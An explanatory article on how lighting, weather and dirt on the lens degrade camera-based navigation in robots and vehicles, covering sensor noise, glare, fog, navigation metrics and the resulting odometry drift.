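# How lighting and other environmental conditions make camera-guided robots and vehicles fail

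## How robots and vehicles navigate by camera

Camera navigation, or visual navigation, means steering a robot or vehicle using images of its surroundings. Robot vacuum cleaners, drones, household robots and cars use it, usually alongside other sensors. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, trace it to the 1980s and to vehicles such as Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab. The light that reaches a camera depends on environmental conditions as well as the shape of the room or road ahead. An environmental condition is a property of the surroundings, such as light level, glare, fog, dust or a dirty lens, that changes what a sensor records. These conditions can greatly change how a route looks to the camera even when the route itself is the same.

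In *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated household robot on 200 searches for household objects. The robot was controlled by SPOC, a neural network that had learned to move through homes by copying shortest routes. They varied the intensity of the room lighting from 0 to 2 on the simulator's scale, in steps of 0.1. The share of searches that ended at the object rose and fell irregularly with the intensity, and the best and worst settings differed by nearly ten percentage points. The robot found some objects under one setting but missed them under another.

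The ten-point gap between the best and worst settings is weaker evidence than it looks. If about half of 200 independent searches succeed, the success rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and comparing the best and worst of 21 settings widens the gap that chance produces. Using the same searches at every setting removes some of this noise, but not the part from the robot's own randomness, since SPOC draws its movements from a probability distribution. Knowing where light enters the system makes it easier to judge whether light matters to such a robot.

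### From light to movement and back

Suomela, Arachchige and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation*, drove a small wheeled robot through an apartment, offices, university halls and a nuclear fallout shelter. Their robot is a good example because each step in how it navigates can be seen.

Light from lamps and windows bounces off floors and furniture and passes through the lens. Each pixel on the sensor converts this light into electric charge for a short time, called the exposure, and the camera's electronics turn the charge into a number. In a dim room, most cameras automatically lengthen the exposure or amplify the signal more, up to some limit. The lighting therefore affects the image before any navigation software runs.

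The image then goes to the navigation model, which is the software that turns sensor readings and a goal into movements. Here it is a neural network named FAINT. FAINT receives the six latest images and a stored picture of the next spot on the route. One part of the network reduces each image to a compact description of its contents, and another compares the current view with the stored picture to find shared features. The network uses these matches to produce a short series of waypoints, each a position and heading relative to the robot, and a simple controller converts them into speed commands. This cycle runs four times a second, so at 0.3 metres per second the robot moves about 7.5 centimetres before the camera takes its next picture.

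Li and colleagues write the loop in three lines:

o_t = r(E, s_t, l_t)

a_t ~ π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t, I)

s_{t+1} = Φ(s_t, a_t)

Here o_t is the observation, the image at step t. It depends on the environment E, the robot's pose s_t (its position and heading) and the light l_t. The function r represents the whole process that turns the scene into the finished image. The navigation model is the policy π, which assigns a probability to each possible action given the instruction I and all images so far. The robot draws its action a_t from that distribution, and the function Φ gives the resulting pose.

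The light l_t appears only in the first line, so it can change the robot's movement only by changing the image. Fog or dirt on the lens can take the place of l_t. Some conditions also change Φ. Rain, for example, blurs the view and lengthens braking distances. On real machines Φ is also noisy, because wheels slip and motors respond unevenly, so Wang and colleagues add a random disturbance to it.

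### What the machines have to do

In cars, the two basic camera tasks are lane following and obstacle detection. A lane-following system finds the lane markings or road edge in the image, estimates the car's position relative to them and steers to keep it in its lane. An obstacle detector identifies vehicles, pedestrians and other objects, and the car brakes or swerves if one is in its path. Neither task requires the car to know where in the city it is.

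Other machines do need to know their position. Visual odometry estimates a robot's own motion by tracking how points in the image shift between frames. If a table corner slides left, for example, the camera has probably turned or moved right. Each estimate has a small error and the errors add up, so the robot gradually loses track of where it is. Place recognition can correct this drift by comparing the current view with stored pictures of known places. Many systems do both while building their own map, a technique called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM).

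Home robots have used such systems for years. According to IEEE Spectrum's *iRobot brings visual mapping and navigation to the Roomba 980*, the Roomba 980 vacuum cleaner used a 75-cent camera to build a picture-based map, which it combined with odometry from a sensor on its underside. MIT Technology Review adds that the Roomba also used proximity sensors, so it could still navigate with a cat sitting on the camera. In *How does my robot navigate in the dark?*, Dyson community manager Stuart writes that the company's robot vacuums are not designed for complete darkness. Stuart also advises owners to close the curtains against uneven light and notes that two models switch on LEDs to brighten dark areas.

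Suomela's robot used place recognition to choose its next target picture. An operator first steered it along the route while it stored a picture every five seconds, or about every metre and a half, and the robot later retraced the route from picture to picture. On four routes where the light had changed between the two trips, FAINT completed all 12 of its runs, while three earlier systems, NoMaD, PlaceNav and ViNT, completed none. Because FAINT is the researchers' own design and the earlier systems also struggled on some routes where the light had not changed, a controlled test on one easy route is more telling. The team stored one set of pictures at 220 lux (ordinary indoor lighting) and another at 25 lux (dim), then varied the light during the drive. With the dim set, ViNT succeeded only when the light was equally dim. FAINT, which uses a different image encoder, succeeded at every light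 level with either set.

In object navigation, a robot without a map must find and reach an object of a named category, such as a chair, in an unfamiliar building. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) counts an attempt as successful only if the robot issues a stop command close to the object (the paper suggests within one metre). The robot must be at a place where it can physically stand, with the object in view or viewable from that spot.

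In vision-and-language navigation, a robot receives its goal in ordinary language, such as a route description that ends beside a kitchen sink, and has to connect the words with what its camera records. Wang and colleagues report that success in unfamiliar simulated buildings has risen from about 20% for the first system in 2018 to more than 85% for the best recent ones. Physical buildings are harder. In their own trials, one model that uses only colour images and outputs movements directly fell from 61% success in simulation to 22% on a real robot. A system that first chooses a waypoint and leaves the driving to a separate controller reached 51%. Simulators differ from real buildings in many ways besides lighting, so these figures are weak evidence of how much lighting contributes to the gap.

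### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, engineers feed a model recorded images and compare each output with what a human driver or a reference planner did at that moment. The model's output does not affect which image comes next. Open-loop tests are cheap and repeatable, and they suit narrow questions, such as whether a detector still finds a pedestrian at dusk. In a closed-loop test, the model's output moves the machine, either in a simulator or on real ground, so the next image depends on where the machine ended up.

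A robot can perform better or worse in a closed loop than its open-loop test results suggest. A wrong turn that counts as an error in an open-loop test may do no harm in a closed loop, because the next images show the mistake and the robot steers back. But a steering bias too small to notice in individual frames can take the robot towards a wall, and on the way its camera can encounter views that were not in the training data.

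Suomela and colleagues measured how much that second effect can matter. They trained one version of FAINT only on images from an expert's shortest routes. For another, they let the model steer during part of the data collection and recorded what the expert would have done from wherever it ended up. In simulation, the first version succeeded on 87% of routes and the second on 91%. On the real robot, over 30 runs each, they succeeded on 23% and 80%. The researchers attribute the difference to errors that compound more strongly in the real world. A recording of a competent driver contains few images from positions that only a driving error would lead to, so an open-loop test on that recording has the same gap as the first version's training. The similar results in simulation show that even a closed-loop test can miss weaknesses in a simulator that appear in a real corridor.

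### Success rate, SPL and attack success rate

An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot reaches its goal and stops there. With S_i = 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, over N episodes:

SR = (1/N) Σ S_i

Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, argued for the stop signal on the ground that a robot should know it has arrived and not merely stumble across the goal. They also proposed a measure that takes account of detours, success weighted by path length, or SPL:

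SPL = (1/N) Σ S_i · d_i / max(p_i, d_i)

where d_i is the length of the shortest route and p_i the length of the route the robot took. A success by the shortest route counts as 1, a success by a route twice as long counts as one half, and a failure counts as 0.

The attack success rate, or ASR, compares two runs of the same episodes, one under normal conditions and one under attack. Li and colleagues define it over the episodes that succeed normally:

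ASR = (episodes that succeed normally and fail under attack) / (episodes that succeed normally)

Suppose a robot attempts four searches in normal light, and then someone dims the lamp and it attempts them again.

| Episode | Shortest route | Normal light | Dimmed light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | arrives after 10 m | arrives after 20 m |
| 2 | 8 m | arrives after 10 m | fails |
| 3 | 6 m | arrives after 12 m | arrives after 12 m |
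| 4 | 5 m | fails | arrives after 10 m |

In normal light the success rate is 3/4, or 75%, and the SPL is (1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.575. In dimmed light the success rate is still 75%, but the SPL falls to (0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.375. The attack success rate is 1/3, or 33%, because only episode 2 failed in dimmed light out of the three episodes that succeeded in normal light. Episode 4 is not counted because it failed in normal light, although it succeeded in dimmed light. The attack success rate can therefore be well above zero even when the overall success rate does not fall. A robot that chooses its actions at random could also produce a rate above zero without any change in lighting, so the figure needs to be compared with the result of a repeat run in normal light.

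Batra and colleagues point out that SPL treats a near miss and a refusal to move as the same failure, and that turning on the spot doesn't lower the score because only distance counts. A robot that spins around in a dark room looking for something it recognises can therefore still get a perfect score. Tests also differ in how close the robot must get to the goal. Vision-and-language tests typically allow three metres, whereas Anderson and colleagues recommend twice the robot's width as the default. Suomela counted a run as a success when the robot's place-recognition software matched the view to the last stored picture, so in a test of lighting the success criterion itself depends on the light.

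How much poor lighting harms navigation depends on how dark it gets and on what the robot has besides a colour camera. *LCLA* (2026) tested a language-guided agent in the same simulated room at five light levels. With one image encoder, SigLIP, its success rate fell from 77.1% at the default level to 64.6% in very low light. With another, CLIP, it fell from 62.5% to 53.8%, but moderately low light did no harm. SPL, which combines success with path length, almost equalled the success rate in each case, so the agent took nearly the shortest route when it reached its goal. A physical robot in *NavTrust* (2026) behaved differently when its colour images were darkened and made noisy. A model that used only colour failed, while one that also measured depth still arrived but took 50 steps instead of 25. Milder changes do less damage. In *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?* (2026), they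 lowered the success rates of two recent models by between 3.2 and 4.3 points.

### Accident and attack

All of these tests measure the effects of changed light, regardless of whether anyone intended harm. Research on attacks uses the term "adversarial example" for an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. The term originally referred to changes to an image file too faint for a person to notice, but the alteration can also be physical. *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents* (2024) lists stickers, T-shirts and solid objects whose patterns cause errors when a camera photographs them. The attack in that paper is white-box, meaning that the attacker uses the model's internal parameters, in this case to calculate what an object in a simulated home should look like to mislead the robot. A black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals and instead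 tries inputs and observes what the system does. Li and colleagues went on to search for harmful lamp settings in this way, but their search had access to the robot's position and heading, so a black-box attacker may still know a good deal about the system.

*Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025), a survey from the University of Exeter, lists lighting conditions alongside adversarial patches as physical attacks. An attacker has to design the pattern on a patch, but can change the lighting just by turning down a lamp. Lighting also changes at dusk without an attacker, which raises the question of when a condition counts as an attack.

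## How light, weather and dirt change the image

A camera that works perfectly can still record a poor image. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026), a catalogue of car sensor problems, separates such cases from breakdowns. The safety standard ISO 26262 covers parts that malfunction, while ISO 21448 covers equipment that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera facing low sun, fog or raindrops on its lens. A working camera's limits come mostly from physics, and a few short formulas show how large they are.

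### Darkness and noise

Light arrives as separate photons at random moments, so the number of electrons they release in a pixel varies from one picture to the next, even with the same wall and the same lamp. This variation, known as shot noise, follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. If a pixel collects N electrons on average, its signal-to-noise ratio is

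SNR = N / √N = √N

A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, so its value varies by about 1%. With 100 electrons, the ratio is 10 and the value varies by 10%. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) notes that even a perfect sensor would have shot noise. The photon count is proportional to the light's power and the exposure time (*Notes on Images and Communication*, 2026), so doubling the ratio takes four times the light or exposure time.

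Real sensors add noise of their own. Read noise arises when the electronics turn charge into a voltage, and it is the same in bright and dim light. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) also counts banding and the rounding of voltages to digital levels. With read noise of σ electrons, the ratio becomes

SNR = N / √(N + σ²)

If the read noise σ is 5 electrons, it makes almost no difference to a signal of 10,000 electrons. It lowers the signal-to-noise ratio from 10 to 8.9 at 100 electrons, and from 3.2 to 1.7 at 10 electrons. Brightening the finished picture doesn't help, because it multiplies signal and noise equally.

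Gilroy (2016), in *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications*, studied this problem with the car-camera maker Valeo. A useful measure is the absolute sensitivity threshold, the number of photons at which the signal equals the noise. In the example above it is about 5.5 electrons, or 8 photons if the pixel converts 70% of photons into electrons. Gilroy reports that good sensors exceeded 70% in 2016, so converting every photon would raise a shot-noise-limited signal-to-noise ratio by at most a fifth (√(1/0.7) ≈ 1.2). Manufacturers also want smaller pixels, for finer detail and lower cost, but a pixel half as wide catches a quarter of the light.

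Some of the noise in a car camera's images comes from outside the sensor. Gilroy traced horizontal stripes to electrical noise on the power supply. A bright scene can hide such stripes, but at night they may be as strong as the signal from the scene.

### Long exposures and motion blur

During a long exposure the robot keeps moving, which smears the image. For a turning camera, the length of the smear in pixels is roughly

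b ≈ ω · t · f

where ω is the rotation rate in radians per second, t the exposure time in seconds and f the focal length in pixels. A robot that turns at 1 radian per second (57 degrees per second), with an exposure of 0.02 seconds and a focal length of 600 pixels, smears every point over 12 pixels. That is enough to merge a thin chair leg with the wall behind it.

Driving past an object blurs it too. If the object is Z metres away and crosses the view at v metres per second, the smear is v · t · f / Z. Suomela's robot drives at 0.3 metres per second, so with the same camera a table leg one metre away smears across 3.6 pixels. Turning in the dark therefore blurs the image more than driving slowly does.

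Lenses with a narrow field of view magnify motion blur. Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, tested a long-range road camera with a 25-millimetre lens and pixels 3 micrometres wide, equivalent to a focal length of about 8,300 pixels. If a bump tilts such a camera at only 0.1 radians per second, a 0.02-second exposure blurs the road ahead across 17 pixels.

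Shortening the exposure reduces blur but makes the image noisier. If a 20-millisecond exposure gives 100 electrons and 12 pixels of blur, a 5-millisecond exposure gives 3 pixels of blur but only 25 electrons, and shot noise alone limits the signal-to-noise ratio to 5. No exposure setting avoids both problems when a robot turns fast in a dark room.

### Glare and high contrast

A pixel can hold only so many electrons. Once it is full, or saturated, more light no longer changes its value, so a bright sky and a white lorry in front of it may come out as the same white. Dynamic range is the ratio between the largest and smallest light levels in a scene, or between the largest and smallest levels that a camera can record. Engineers usually give it in decibels:

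DR = 20 · log₁₀(largest / smallest)

*Smart Cameras* (2020) gives the dynamic range of natural scenes as more than 100,000 to 1. *Neural Block-wise Auto-exposure for Single-Shot High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2026) gives the ranges of the most extreme scenes, the eye and an ordinary image file.

| | Ratio | Decibels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 8-bit image | 256:1 | 48 |
| Pixel holding 10,000 electrons, with read noise of 5 | 2,000:1 | 66 |
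| Human eye | 10,000:1 to 1,000,000:1 | 80 to 120 |
| Natural scene | over 100,000:1 | over 100 |
| Most extreme scene | 100,000,000:1 | 160 |

With a single exposure, a camera often loses detail in either the highlights or the shadows. *A closed-loop all-electronic pixel-wise adaptive imaging system for high dynamic range video* (2019) shows both losses with a backlit cardboard sun with a smiling face. At 30 milliseconds the face is clear but the background is dark, while at 240 milliseconds the lettering in the background is legible but the face is washed out. The researchers' sensor captured both by giving each pixel its own exposure time, which most cameras can't do. Overexposure also makes blur harder to deal with. In *Video frame interpolation for high dynamic range sequences captured with dual-exposure sensors* (2022), the software's motion estimates became less accurate where overexposure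 completely covered a blurred object.

The sun or a headlight can also spoil parts of the image beyond the light source itself. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025), which deals with spacecraft cameras, distinguishes flares (distinct bright shapes) from glare (a diffuse haze). Both come from light bouncing around inside the lens. *Automatic Flare Spot Artifact Detection and Removal in Photographs* (2021) adds that the source may lie outside the field of view, and that lenses with more elements produce more ghost images. The number grows quickly because each ghost needs two reflections and any two surfaces can produce them, so a lens with 12 surfaces has 66 possible pairs.

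Haze lowers contrast by adding the same amount of light everywhere. If a white marking has brightness W, the road has brightness B and the haze adds V to each, the contrast is

C = (W − B) / (W + B + 2V)

With W = 100 and B = 20, the contrast is 0.67 without haze and 0.33 when V = 60. Opticians measure this effect by comparing black and white areas in a test picture. According to *A True Assessment of Flat Lenses for Broadband Imaging Applications* (2021), the result depends on the light around the test target, so a lens that did well in a laboratory may do badly facing a low sun. The haze usually disappears when the light is gone, but very intense light can do lasting harm, and Possenti and colleagues list lidar lasers as a possible cause of permanent damage to a camera's pixels.

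Automatic exposure corrects for changes in brightness only after they happen, because the camera measures the brightness of one picture to set the exposure for later ones. When a car leaves a tunnel for daylight a thousand times brighter, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second and can at most halve the exposure each time needs ten pictures, or a third of a second, to adjust. At 90 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 8 metres in that time. A better controller would shorten the delay, but the first picture would still be overexposed.

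Indoors, the same third of a second matters less. After someone switches off a lamp, a robot moving at 0.3 metres per second travels 10 centimetres before its camera has adjusted. The image then stays noisy and blurred for as long as the lamp is off.

### Shadows, colour casts and flicker

A pixel's value is roughly the product of how much light falls on a surface and how much of it the surface reflects. Software can't separate the two from the value alone. White lane paint that reflects 60% of the light, in a shadow that receives a sixth of the sunlight, has the same brightness as asphalt that reflects 10% in full sun. Software can usually resolve this by using the surrounding pixels, because a shadow darkens everything under it by a similar factor. But the shadow's edge still appears in the image as a line that isn't on the road.

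Shadows also move. When the sun is 10 degrees above the horizon, a 5-metre pole casts a 28-metre shadow, and an hour later that shadow lies in a quite different place. A robot that compares its view with pictures from another time of day has to match scenes in which some of the most prominent edges have moved or disappeared.

Coloured light changes a camera's red, green and blue signals by different amounts. Under a warm lamp, light from a white wall might produce 1,000 electrons in a red pixel and only 250 in a blue one. Automatic white balance multiplies the blue signal by four, so the wall looks white again, but the signal-to-noise ratio is still 16 for blue, compared with 32 for red. If a lamp emits almost no blue, the camera can't distinguish two surfaces that differ only in how they reflect blue.

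Many lamps flicker too fast for people to notice. On European mains power, they typically brighten and dim 100 times a second. A 10-millisecond exposure covers one complete cycle and averages out the flicker, while a shorter one may catch a bright or a dark part. Many sensors record each row of pixels slightly after the previous one, so flicker appears as light and dark bands across the picture. A short exposure can miss an LED signal entirely if the LED switches fully on and off. If a traffic light is on for 3 milliseconds and off for 7, a 1-millisecond exposure falls entirely within the dark part 60% of the time, and the signal looks unlit in the image. This failure tends to occur in bright sunshine, when cameras need such short exposures.

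### Fog, smoke and dust

Droplets in fog scatter light from distant objects out of its path to the camera, and scatter daylight from elsewhere into it. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, use the standard equation for both effects to add fog to simulated road scenes:

I = J · e^(−βd) + A · (1 − e^(−βd))

I is the light that reaches the pixel, J the light it would receive in clear air, A the brightness of the fog itself and d the distance to the object. The extinction coefficient β measures the density of the fog. Fog adds the same amount of light to two surfaces at the same distance, so the difference in brightness between them is multiplied by e^(−βd). Distant objects therefore fade into the fog while near ones remain fairly clear.

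Visibility is the distance at which only a small fraction of the original contrast remains. If that fraction is 2%, visibility equals ln(50)/β, or about 3.9/β. At a visibility of 100 metres, β is 0.039 per metre, so an object 50 metres away keeps e^(−1.96), or 14%, of its contrast.

Many current sources use 5% instead, including the World Meteorological Organization's definition of meteorological optical range. Visibility is then 3.0/β, and 22% of the contrast remains at half that distance. The two conventions are easy to mix up. In *Reading the Fog*, Lee (2026) used a car's lidar to measure β in heavy fog on a test track, found values of 0.21 to 0.22 per metre and calculated a range of about 17 to 19 metres. Lee calls 3.912 the constant for 5%, but it is the constant for 2%. The 5% constant would give about 14 metres, and the 4-metre difference is considerable when calculating a car's safe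 speed.

Smoke and airborne dust dim and veil the view in the same way, but they are rarely uniform. A plume may hide one doorway and leave the next one clear, so β changes along the line of sight and a single value can't correct the whole image. Lamps on the robot can worsen the view by lighting up the particles directly in front of the lens. *ShotcreteDepth* (2026) describes a difficult case, a sealed building site where machines spray concrete, the only light is artificial, and dust builds up rapidly.

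### Rain, snow and dirt on the lens

Rain reduces contrast in a similar way to fog, and it also adds streaks to the image. A large drop falls at up to 9 metres per second, so it can move 9 centimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure. The drop then leaves a streak up to 27 pixels long if it is two metres in front of a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels.

Drops that land on the camera can affect the image more than drops in the air. Smith and colleagues, from Britain's National Physical Laboratory and the Met Office, ran cameras, lidars and radars outdoors at Cardington from January 2022 to March 2024. In that time the site had 1,062 hours of rain and 206 hours with visibility below one kilometre. The team measured the finest striped pattern that kept half its contrast in the image. On a dry, overcast day, each pair of light and dark stripes in that pattern spanned about five pixels.

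On a very wet day in October 2022, the camera's sharpness fell as the first, heavy burst of rain grew stronger. Later that day, in much lighter rain of under 7 millimetres an hour, the image stayed sharp for about half an hour. Then drops began to form on the window of the camera's housing, and sharpness at times fell below the values recorded in the heavy rain. A weather report of light rain would not have predicted this. The measurements probably understate the loss of sharpness, because the team left out pictures in which drops hid the test pattern or the contrast was too low to analyse.

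A drop on the window acts as a small lens and bends the light passing through it, whereas dirt blocks light. A small speck is too close to the camera to be in focus, so it produces a broad, faint smudge rather than a black dot. If a speck 1 millimetre wide sits in front of a lens opening 2 millimetres wide, it blocks up to a quarter of the light from part of the picture. A layer of mud wider than the opening blocks all of it.

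Snow combines several of these effects. Flakes in the air hide parts of the view, and wet snow sticks to the lens. Snow on the ground covers lane markings and kerbs, and is so bright that automatic exposure tends to darken the whole picture, including any pedestrian in a dark coat.

### Information loss and distribution shift

Any of these conditions can harm a navigation model's performance in two ways. One is information loss, where the image lacks details that no later processing can recover from that image alone. The other is distribution shift, where the image differs from those in the model's training data, even if every detail is still there. Further training can fix distribution shift, but information loss requires more light, a cleaner lens, another picture or another sensor.

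Halving every pixel value, with no rounding and no added noise, would be pure distribution shift. Doubling the values restores the picture exactly, although a model that has never received dark images may fail on it. Saturation is information loss. A model could learn from thousands of overexposed pictures what usually lies behind a white patch, but it would be guessing. Information theory has a general form of this limit, the data-processing inequality. If X is the scene, Y the image and Z anything that software computes from the image alone, then

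MI(X; Z) ≤ MI(X; Y)

where MI, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Software that sharpens, brightens or removes fog can make the remaining information easier to use, but it can't add to it.

Fog causes both kinds of harm at once. Suppose that in clear air a pedestrian's coat yields 8,000 electrons per pixel and the wall behind yields 4,000. The difference is about 37 times the combined shot noise. Fog then cuts the contrast to 14%, and it is bright enough that it would yield 10,000 electrons per pixel if it hid the scene completely. The two pixels now collect roughly 9,700 and 9,200 electrons, and the difference is only 4 times the noise. The image turns pale grey, a distribution shift that software can undo by subtracting the grey and stretching the remaining contrast. But stretching also multiplies the noise by seven, so the difference remains 4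 times the noise. At dusk, with a tenth of the light, it would be 1.3 times the noise, and the pedestrian would be very hard to find.

FogDrive allows a rough estimate of how much each contributes. Panwar and colleagues trained one vehicle detector on clear images and another on foggy ones, and tested both on the same simulated streets. They also tested the first detector on images after a standard program, DCP, had removed some of the fog. The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the vehicles with fewer false alarms.

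| Detector | Clear | Visibility 165 m | 100 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images | 0.692 | 0.561 | 0.459 | 0.272 |
| The same, after fog removal | – | 0.627 | 0.557 | 0.438 |
| Trained on foggy images | – | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.647 |

The densest fog lowered the first detector's score by 0.420. Training on fog recovered 0.375 of that, nearly nine tenths, so most of the loss in this test was due to distribution shift. The fog-removal result also supports this, because the program raised the score from 0.272 to 0.438 without adding any information about the street. The remaining gap of 0.045 is too small to interpret with confidence, since the fog-trained detector scored higher at 100 metres' visibility than at 165, which suggests that scores vary by a few hundredths for reasons other than fog density.

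Real fog probably destroys more image information than FogDrive's simulated fog, because the equation used to generate the images leaves out sensor noise, which makes faint contrast unrecoverable. The test also includes nearby vehicles, and at 15 metres even the densest fog leaves 41% of the contrast. The result shows that, at least in simulation, a camera image taken in fog can contain much more information than a detector not trained on fog extracts. It is weak evidence of how far away a real car could detect a pedestrian on a foggy night.

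### Depth cameras, lidar, radar and thermal cameras

Some depth cameras measure distance by comparing the images from two lenses, and noise, blur and fog affect them as they do any other camera. A matching error of e pixels causes a distance error of about Z²·e / (f·s), where Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels and s the spacing between the lenses. With a focal length of 600 pixels and lenses 10 centimetres apart, a half-pixel matching error causes a distance error of less than 1 centimetre at one metre but 13 centimetres at four metres.

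Other depth cameras emit infrared light and time its return, so they work in the dark. Sunlight also contains infrared, and its shot noise can obscure the signal. If the camera's own light yields 1,000 electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio is 32 indoors but falls to 3 if sunlight adds 99,000 electrons. Some surfaces cause errors in any light. *NavTrust* lists missing readings at glass and mirrors, and distances overestimated because the light bounced off a corner on its way back.

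Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and doesn't need daylight. Fog weakens each pulse on the way out and again on the way back, leaving a fraction e^(−2βd) of its clear-air energy, where β is the fog's extinction coefficient and d is the distance to the object. If visibility is 100 metres, defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 2%, a pulse from an object 50 metres away returns with only 2% of its clear-air energy. The droplets also reflect some of the light directly, and when that reflection is stronger than the object's, the lidar reports a point in mid-air.

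Sources disagree on whether fog is worse for cameras or for lidar. Panwar and colleagues rank the camera as more affected, while *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) ranks lidar as the most affected sensor. There may be no general answer, because loss of contrast and loss of laser points aren't measured on the same scale. Lidar does badly in smoke and dust. *ShotcreteDepth* reports that one solid-state lidar returned no distances in concrete dust. In the smoke test of *AF-RLIO* (2025), a position-tracking program that relied on lidar failed at once and had a final error of 12.8 metres, against 0.55 to 0.67 metres for three programs that used radar.

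This advantage comes from radar's wavelength. Car radar at 77 gigahertz has waves about 4 millimetres long, and fog droplets, at only 1 to 40 micrometres across, are far too small to scatter them much. In *LiDAR Teach, Radar Repeat* (2026), a robot used radar to retrace a route through dense chemical smoke that severely degraded its lidar data. Raindrops scatter radar more because they are millimetres wide. At Cardington the radar echo from a target fell by about 0.16 decibels for every millimetre of rain per hour. Ordinary rain therefore weakened it by less than a decibel, but in a downpour of more than 100 millimetres an hour, with some hail, the echo from 175 metres away fell by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its strength. Radar also produces a much coarser picture than a camera, and echoes that bounce off walls or other vehicles can show up as obstacles that don't exist.

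Thermal cameras need no light because they record the heat that objects give off, at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres. Smoke scatters these wavelengths much less than visible light. In *FIReStereo* (2024), smoke severely affected the ordinary camera and the lidar, but the thermal camera still gave a clear view. The advantage should be smaller in fog, whose droplets are about as large as the wavelength. *SmokeSeer* (2025) also describes thermal images as low in resolution and contrast, with little of the texture that helps in recognising objects. A recent thermal camera for cars has only 640 by 512 pixels, according to *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*.

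Water on the equipment is a problem for cameras, lidar and radar. At Cardington all three took time to recover after the heavy rain stopped, probably because their windows and the targets were still wet. Even fog weakened the radar echoes over a morning, although visibility hardly changed. Smith and colleagues attribute this to water collecting on the radar and its targets.

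## How a changed image leads to a wrong movement

Navigation software works only from the image, so it can mistake a change in light for movement of the robot, or a familiar street at night for a different street. How far the robot then moves off course depends on the type of system and on whether later images reveal the error.

### Mistaking light for motion

Visual odometry has to find the same surface point in two successive frames. "Direct" methods do this by comparing the brightness of pixels. They rely on brightness constancy, the assumption that a point stays equally bright as it moves across the image. *Some Aspects of Geometric Computer Vision for Analysing Dynamical Scenes* (2019) gives it as

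I(x, t) ≈ I(x + u, t + Δt)

where I is the brightness, x the point's position in the image at time t, and u its shift during the interval Δt. The software searches for the shift that makes the two sides most nearly equal.

Suppose a robot is standing still when someone switches on a lamp. At one edge in the image, brightness rises by 10 levels per pixel from left to right, and the lamp adds 20 levels everywhere. Each brightness value along the edge now appears 2 pixels further left, so the best-fitting shift is 2 pixels, although nothing has moved. With a focal length of 600 pixels, that corresponds to a turn of 0.19 degrees. An edge that gets darker from left to right produces a false shift to the right, so in a room with many edges much of the error cancels.

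According to *Challenges in Monocular Visual Odometry* (2017), rapid lighting changes drastically reduce the performance of direct methods, and automatic exposure also disrupts them. *Direct Visual Odometry using Bit-Planes* (2016) describes the most common remedy, estimating a change in brightness along with the motion, for example by assuming that every pixel's brightness has been multiplied by one number and increased by another. This works for a change of exposure, which affects the whole picture alike, but less well for a lamp in a corner, which brightens the nearest wall more than the others. Shiny surfaces, which *How to Train a CAT* (2017) lists as another source of changing brightness, cause a different problem because reflections can move, as when a lamp's reflection slides along a polished floor as the robot moves.

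Feature-based methods compare the pattern around a distinctive point, such as a corner, and can largely ignore uniform changes in brightness. Shadows are harder for them because the edge of a shadow is also a pattern they can track. The shadows of stationary objects move too slowly with the sun to matter between two frames, but a passing person's shadow moves fast enough to matter. The robot's own shadow may travel ahead of it and stay in the same part of the image, as a mark on the floor would if the robot were standing still. Many systems discard points that disagree with the majority, so a shadow does the most harm where the floor has few points to track. A crafted patch can supply misleading points in the same way.

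Bare ground causes trouble even in steady light. If a patch of n pixels has a typical brightness gradient of g levels per pixel, and each pixel has noise of σ levels, the random error in the estimated shift is roughly

error ≈ √2 · σ / (g · √n)

For a pebbly patch with n = 400, g = 10 and σ = 2, the error is 0.014 pixels. For smooth sand with g = 0.2, it is 0.7 pixels, fifty times as much. Fog and dim light also reduce g, so they can make the error on textured ground similar to that on bare ground.

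*DEVO* (2022) compared three tracking systems on the researchers' own recordings at different light levels. Canny-VO, which follows edges in ordinary images and combines them with depth, kept track in bright light but failed in the "darkish", dim, dark and high-contrast recordings. KinectFusion, which uses only a depth sensor, kept track in all of them. So did the DEVO system, which combines a depth sensor with an event camera, a sensor whose pixels report changes in brightness instead of taking whole pictures. Since KinectFusion tracked every recording, the movements can't have been too difficult to track, so the light probably caused Canny-VO's failures.

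### How a small turn becomes a large drift

A small error in heading matters because the robot keeps travelling in the wrong direction. If its heading estimate is wrong by an angle θ, then after L metres it is off course by

sideways error = L · sin θ

A heading error of 2 degrees puts a robot 1.7 metres off course after 50 metres, about twice the width of a doorway. About ten false turns of 0.19 degrees, like the one in the lamp example, would add up to that error if they were all in the same direction.

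Drift grows even faster if the heading error keeps increasing. If it rises steadily from zero to 2 degrees over 50 metres, the robot ends up 0.9 metres off course. After 100 metres at the same rate, the heading is wrong by 4 degrees and the position by 3.5 metres, so doubling the distance quadruples the position error. An error in measured distance is milder, since a robot that overestimates each metre by 2% still overestimates the total by only 2% after a kilometre.

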